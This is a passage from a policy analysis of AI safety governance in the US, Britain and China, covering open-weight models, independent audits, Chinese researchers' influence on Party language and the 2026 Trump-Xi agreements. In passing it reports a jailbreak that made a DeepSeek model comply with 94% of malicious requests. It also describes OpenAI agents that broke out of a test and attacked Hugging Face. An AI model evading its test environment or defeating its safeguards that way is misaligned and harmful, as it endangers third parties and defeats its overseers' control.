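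The US government has encouraged open models too. Its 2025 plan says they have "geostrategic value" and lets developers decide whether to release them. Washington and Beijing each want the rest of the world to build on their own country's models, so they have similar reasons to favor open weights. But CAISI's evaluation stressed the danger of Chinese open models. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

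Britain has concentrated on making open models safer. In 2025 researchers from its institute helped to write *Deep Ignorance*, which tested removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model's training data. The resulting models resisted long attempts to teach them the material, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. In London the following April, the IDAIS scientists asked for this kind of research. The method is useful because it builds the protection into the weights instead of relying on a filter that a user can switch off.

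### Who checks the developers?

California and New York make companies publish their safety frameworks, so a journalist or a competitor can see whether a company has broken its promises. Publication alone doesn't prove that the company's tests were good. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring large developers to have yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Federal testing by CAISI relies mainly on agreements with companies.

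The Manchester Compact would make independent checks an international principle. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's help to developers and other countries, and the institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It has an advantage over many evaluators because it doesn't sell its own model. Its main weakness is that a company can refuse to cooperate.

China has nearly the opposite problem. The CAC can keep a public chatbot off the market, but it doesn't test for catastrophic risks, and the most capable Chinese evaluator, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, isn't independent. Triolo describes the laboratory as a developer of frontier models, a state-supported research institute, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors' models. He found little public evidence that it can demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or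 that its results affect the CAC's decision.

Triolo also makes a fair case for having developers test models. Good evaluation requires access to a model's inner workings and experience of training large systems, and people who build models have both. But a government can hire such people, as Britain did, without asking a developer's employees to evaluate its competitors' models.

The 央广网 report on TC260's latest framework describes roles for companies, regulators, industry associations and the public. An association could, for example, tell companies that use AI about incidents. The World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led makes more demanding proposals, and those on verification and incident reporting are very close to Burnham's second and third guardrails.

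Incident reporting also depends on what happens to the person who reports. Chen wants tougher legal responsibility for AI companies. This could make them more careful, but an engineer who expects prosecution after an accident has good reason to hide it. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by protecting whistleblowers, as does Zhang and colleagues' proposal that Chinese developers investigate failures without assigning blame.

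Public criticism, another check, is much weaker in China. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, argues that the Chinese debate is quiet because of control rather than consent. American employees, journalists and campaigners can attack a company's safety record or the government's policy. A Chinese scientist can warn about AI in general, but saying that a regulator had approved a dangerous model would be much riskier. Publishing more documents won't help much if nobody can safely criticize them.

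### Where Britain is closer to China's researchers

On several of these points, the British government has more in common with the Chinese researchers than with its closest ally:

| Point | US federal government | British government | Chinese safety researchers | Britain is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Direct talks, no global governance | An agreement in the G20 | The UN or a small group of leading countries | The researchers |
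| What safety includes | Mainly threats to national security | Misuse and loss of control | Misuse and loss of control | The researchers |
| Pace | Stay ahead of China | Concern, but no limit | Divided between slowing down and development first | Neither |
| Open weights | Encourage American ones | Research on better safeguards | Staged release after tests | The researchers, slightly |
| Independent checks | Mostly voluntary testing | Independent checks as an international principle | Joint tests, audits and incident reports | The researchers |

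In practice, Britain still works much more closely with the United States than with China. Burnham has named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in his talks, but no Chinese developers. Britain also sided with the United States in Paris. Its renamed institute stresses national security, which limits what it could share with a Chinese laboratory, such as details of a new method of attack.

The institute's proposed standards are probably the best chance for the two to work together. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international evaluation standard like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another proposal there was that countries keep their own rules but agree on how to classify and report incidents. Its supporters pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding dangerous encounters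 while remaining adversaries.

A shared reporting form would suit Burnham, Zeng and Gong Ke, and it wouldn't require anyone to accept a foreign inspector. A right for independent experts to check developers would be much harder to agree on. The G20 works by consensus, so either Trump or Xi could block that right.

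## How much do these researchers influence Beijing?

Several of China's safety researchers have direct access to senior officials, and the leadership now uses some of the same language about risk. The researchers' influence on that language is much harder to establish, because officials and experts borrow each other's phrases and react to the same accidents abroad. The researchers have had little effect on binding rules so far.

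### Briefings to the Politburo

Researchers' most direct route to influence is a Politburo study session, where an expert lectures China's top officials. Zheng Nanning lectured on AI at the session on April 25, 2025. According to the official summary, he also made recommendations, and Xi Jinping then gave a speech. The summary covers Xi's speech in detail but omits the lecture's content, so outsiders can't compare the two.

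Xi asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It is hard to credit this request to Zheng, who warned at WAIC three months later that AI might improve itself beyond human control, because officials were already using similar words. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that countries should "establish effective risk warning and response mechanisms". Zhang also wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The government had added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan two months before Zheng's lecture. Xi had demanded that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" at a Politburo study session in October 2018.

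Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, now says that development is paramount. The leadership seems to want to hear from eminent computer scientists, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. It also listens to businesspeople. According to Singer and colleagues, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company releasing its R1 model in January 2025.

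Xi's speech was still useful to researchers, whoever chose the words. Zhang and colleagues could present the compulsory safety policies they proposed for frontier developers as a way to carry out his instructions. It may be more common for a leader to make a fairly vague request like this and for researchers to try to define it.

### Advisers and standards committees

Xue Lan's advisory work provides the closest match between an expert text and a later official one. In 2021 the committee Xue chaired published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Two years later the foreign ministry included the same requirement in the Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2026 Xi told WAIC that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control", in the translation MIRI quotes.

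Xue's committee probably helped bring this phrase into official use, but that is weak evidence of the researchers' influence on Beijing. The Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee, so the norms were partly official from the start. The phrase is also so general that a diplomat could have written it without reading Xue, and agreeing with it doesn't require anyone to restrict a model.

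Experts on standards committees influence the text directly because they help draft it. The Carnegie Endowment describes version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. So loss of control appears in the framework partly because people who worry about it were involved.

A better measure of influence is how much of this language remains when a text becomes compulsory. By that measure, the researchers have had little influence so far, since the 2025 standard for generative AI dropped its draft's warnings about self-copying and weapons.

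The next test of the researchers' influence will be a compulsory national standard for AI agents, "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". Meng (2026) mentions in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, a People's Daily commentary on managing AI, that the authorities have commissioned the standard, and praises laboratories that have published open-source models for guarding agents. If the standard limits what an agent may do without permission and requires a reliable way to stop it, the researchers will have helped produce a binding rule close to their main concern. If it deals mostly with data leaks and forbidden content, it will resemble the standard for chatbots.

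Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter more through the standing it gives its members than as an organisation. They proposed an early test of that standing at the July 2025 WAIC, based on how seriously top leaders discussed frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the event, but no binding commitment on frontier models followed. In a speech a year later, Xi acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but made no binding commitment on it either.

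### Conferences and the Party press

Researchers also speak at conferences that officials attend or read about. On July 4, 2026, Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to Guancha's *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026). Xi gave his WAIC speech 13 days later, but the timing is only weak evidence that Zeng influenced it. Zeng had been giving the same warning in public since at least 2023, so almost anything Xi said about loss of control would have come after a speech by Zeng.

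Zeng has also reached officials through People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, which they are expected to read. In January 2026 it published his interview on superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), and China Daily ran excerpts in English the next month. Publication in People's Daily made his argument that developers should slow down a respectable one for officials to discuss, though it doesn't mean the Party agreed with him.

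The clearest case of a conference remark reaching a Party text comes from a foreigner, Geoffrey Hinton, who told WAIC in 2025 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI escaping human control completely. Zhong (2026) quoted the estimate in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on the website of Qiushi (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's main theory journal. The article also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because that is its only goal, Elon Musk's warnings, and the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Zhong concluded that loss of control is no longer science fiction, but cited no Chinese researchers.

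The Chinese organisers who gave Hinton a platform can claim some credit for this. But Zhong was writing about the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and used the incident to criticise American policy for paying too little attention to safety. Citing famous Westerners suited that purpose better than citing Chinese professors would have.

The incident may have had more effect than any expert. Five days before Zhong's article, Qiushi's website published a commentary on Xi's speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). It listed biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the misuse of data as the risks of AI, but didn't mention loss of control, although Xi had just done so. Zhong's article, which addressed OpenAI's disclosure, was entirely about loss of control. Researchers had spent years explaining how such an incident could happen, which probably made it easier to understand,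 but loss of control got this much attention only after the incident occurred.

Experts also take up the leadership's language. At WAIC, Xi asked four questions about AI, the first being how humans should get along with machines that begin to think. Within days, People's Daily Overseas Edition's *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026) began a series in which experts answered them. Zhu Konglin, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, explained why Xi's first question was the fundamental one. Li Dehao, who runs a digital industry institute in Guangdong, raised a more specific concern, that some businesses are giving AI lasting goals such as continually making money. An outsider who found the same phrases in Xi's speech and these interviews could easily get the direction of influence wrong.

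Party editors have published opposing views of AI. In January 2026, Zeng told People's Daily readers that a superintelligence would be something like a life form. In June, Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a sister journal of Qiushi, argued that AI is a tool with no consciousness or will of its own. It called the fear that machines will replace people a confusion that could lead to "strategic misjudgement" if nobody cleared it up. The Party had not settled on an official answer, so both had room to argue.

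### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments began working together on AI in May 2026, when Trump visited China. Wang counts an agreement to cooperate on "AI guardrails" among the visit's few concrete results. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

A channel for "superintelligence" incidents doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing has accepted Zeng's greatest fear. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If this is only a new name for the technology, the channel could cover ordinary accidents, and its title isn't evidence that Chinese officials expect AI to surpass people.

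Chinese researchers had asked for something similar. In August, a month before the summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested that the two countries discuss crisis communication and risk evaluation. But hotlines are common in diplomacy, and American officials could have proposed one on their own. The agreement shows that both governments found Xiao's idea acceptable, but not that they got it from Xiao.

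Officials were due to meet for the dialogue in November, but by early December neither government appears to have confirmed that they did. The channel may not be very useful without such meetings, because specialists would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report it and who answers the call.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the leaders that he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the next day Trump announced that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails".

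The most specific commitment came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as telling CNBC that the leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is much broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also leaves more room for interpretation, because approving a list of targets without time to check it could count as taking part.

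Researchers may have helped prepare this agreement. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, so people close to both governments had discussed military AI for years. But the details of the November agreement come from American officials. jacquesthibs found that China's record of the meeting adds little, so it is hard to say what Beijing thinks it promised.

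The dispute over chips continued throughout. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported no resolution on AI chips or export controls. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts named new American restrictions on AI chips as one of the main threats to the improved relationship. A Chinese adviser who recommends sharing incident reports with Washington has to persuade officials whose country's companies are losing access to American hardware.

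### Qiushi's warning of an "intelligence explosion"

The most striking evidence that the researchers' ideas are spreading is an article Qiushi published on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs quotes, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

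An intelligence explosion is the rapid increase in ability that recursive self-improvement could cause. This idea is easier to trace than keeping AI under human control because it is much more specific. Zheng described it on one slide at WAIC in July 2025. Xue told People's Daily a year later that runaway self-improvement was a stage people must avoid. TC260 included the trend towards recursive self-improvement in its framework that September, and Qiushi's article followed two months later.

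This sequence is the best evidence that Chinese researchers have influenced how the Party talks about AI, because a general wish for safety wouldn't produce such a specific warning. It isn't conclusive, though, because Qiushi's editors could have taken the idea from Dario Amodei while rejecting his remedy. His September essay had centred on self-improvement, and Chinese media discussed it at length.

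The warning's authority is also unclear. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may treat it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese term 智能爆发 is ambiguous too, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which might only be a period of fast progress. Qiushi didn't call for slower development, although a threat to human survival would seem to justify at least some delay.

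Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the process that Qiushi described. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, their executives may see self-improvement as a way to save engineers' time rather than as the start of a process they might be unable to stop. The researchers have not yet persuaded the people who build the models, and no regulator has required those developers to take the researchers' concerns into account.

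### Ministries and adoption targets

The strongest competing influence is the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, which set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035.

Targets that set a percentage and a deadline are useful for managing officials. A minister can ask provincial officials about their progress, and they can subsidise purchases until the figure rises. No comparable target exists for tests of dangerous capabilities or for the share of frontier models that outsiders have examined. Officials who delay an AI agent because of an unlikely catastrophe will therefore miss a target, but if they approve it, they will probably never face consequences from the risk.

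Under the targets, wider use of agents also counts as success, while TC260 treats agents as a growing source of danger. These positions are compatible if the safety rules are in place before agents spread. Meng mentioned the compulsory agent standard in August 2026, less than a year and a half before the end of 2027.

The ministries that promote AI and those that guard against threats from it also have powers that professors lack. The planning commission and the industry ministry can direct money and set industrial policy, the internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, and the Ministry of State Security can investigate people. The security minister, Chen Yixin, did not include loss of control among the dangers he listed in his September essay. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find that the researchers' own network, CnAISDA, includes the China Center for Information Industry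 Development, which has little connection to AI safety. They suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.

Frontier safety was once an even lower priority in Beijing. In a 2024 interview with China Media Project, an analyst explained that Chinese leaders used to see AI governance mainly as a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the internet regulator, but had come to see it as a question of national power. That July, the Party leadership put its call for an AI supervision system in a section on public safety, not on online content. This shift gave scientists a chance to influence policy, but it also brought in more ministries with goals of their own. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to competition and technological progress.

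The researchers seem to have the most success when their advice also suits a powerful ministry. Emergency planning, limits on AI agents in government offices and defence against AI cyberattacks all appeal to security officials, and the state has acted on each of them. Compulsory tests for deception or for help with biological weapons would mostly delay companies, and no ministry has yet taken them up. This selective response fits a September report in The Straits Times that Chinese policymakers were preparing for "some of the same risks" that worry American researchers.

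### Promising signals or a bid for advantage?

MIRI's memo gives the most optimistic reading of the evidence. It traces China's willingness to engage on AI governance to 2017 and collects statements from Xi, Ding Xuexiang, Li Qiang and Chinese diplomats, as well as from Zeng, Xue and Yao. On this reading, if the country's leaders and its best-known scientists both say that AI could escape human control, Western governments should be able to find a partner in Beijing. MIRI has a reason to look for such a partner, because it wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, but the quotations are real and some are quite strong.

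Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk see much of the same activity as a threat. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), they argue that China uses governance to gain a commercial and diplomatic advantage, roughly as follows:

1. Countries are still deciding how to regulate AI, and the country that shapes the standards can give its own companies a lead.
2. China offers developing countries "inclusive" and "development-centric" AI, while the United States avoids multilateral forums.
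3. Cheap Chinese open-weight models spread at the same time and bring Chinese standards with them.
4. If other countries adopt those standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to export AI, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices.

Wong and Fedasiuk add that China can improve its reputation even if it is insincere. They also argue that Chinese rules contain the Party's political preferences. CAICT's safety benchmark, for example, has a "content safety" category that covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. China Media Project similarly warns Western researchers not to assume that China's idea of AI safety is converging with theirs.

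The evidence cited for both readings includes a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026, at which Zeng and Xue spoke by video. MIRI quotes them as signs of concern, while Wong and Fedasiuk see them as experts involved in Beijing's governance work who were advertising China's contributions on Capitol Hill. Zeng warned that nobody can keep superintelligence safe enough. This fits MIRI's reading better, since the warning applies to Chinese laboratories as much as American ones and is a strange way to promote Chinese AI. Xue's complaint that regional and bilateral agreements are fragmented and less effective than they should be could also be sincere, but it helps the case for a global body like the one China was about to open in Shanghai.

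If China has been sending promising signals since 2017, as MIRI believes, it is hard to explain why nine years later it still has no compulsory test for the dangers Xi and Zeng describe. The 2017 document MIRI cites was mainly a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The memo also leaves out evidence against its case, such as Chen's list of risks and the AI+ targets. It puts scientists next to heads of government, which makes the scientists' fears look more like state policy than they are.

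Wong and Fedasiuk's reading explains WAICO, the training places and Xi's appeal in Shenzhen well, since that appeal let him look responsible on the day Trump rejected global rules. It is a poor explanation of what the Party tells its own members. Qiushi's November article and Zeng's interview in People's Daily were in Chinese and for domestic readers, so they could do little for China's reputation in Ethiopia or Brazil. A plan to win export markets also doesn't explain why TC260 would tell Chinese engineers to treat deception as an inherent defect of their models. An incident channel with Washington is an odd choice too for a government that only wants influence in the developing world, because using it properly would mean admitting Chinese failures to China's main rival.

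Wong and Fedasiuk published their article in May, before most of this evidence existed, but their advice still holds. They want the United States to help shape international rules on AI instead of staying away. If Chinese leaders are worried, American officials would find people to work with at meetings on those rules. If Chinese leaders mostly want an advantage, American absence makes it easier to get.
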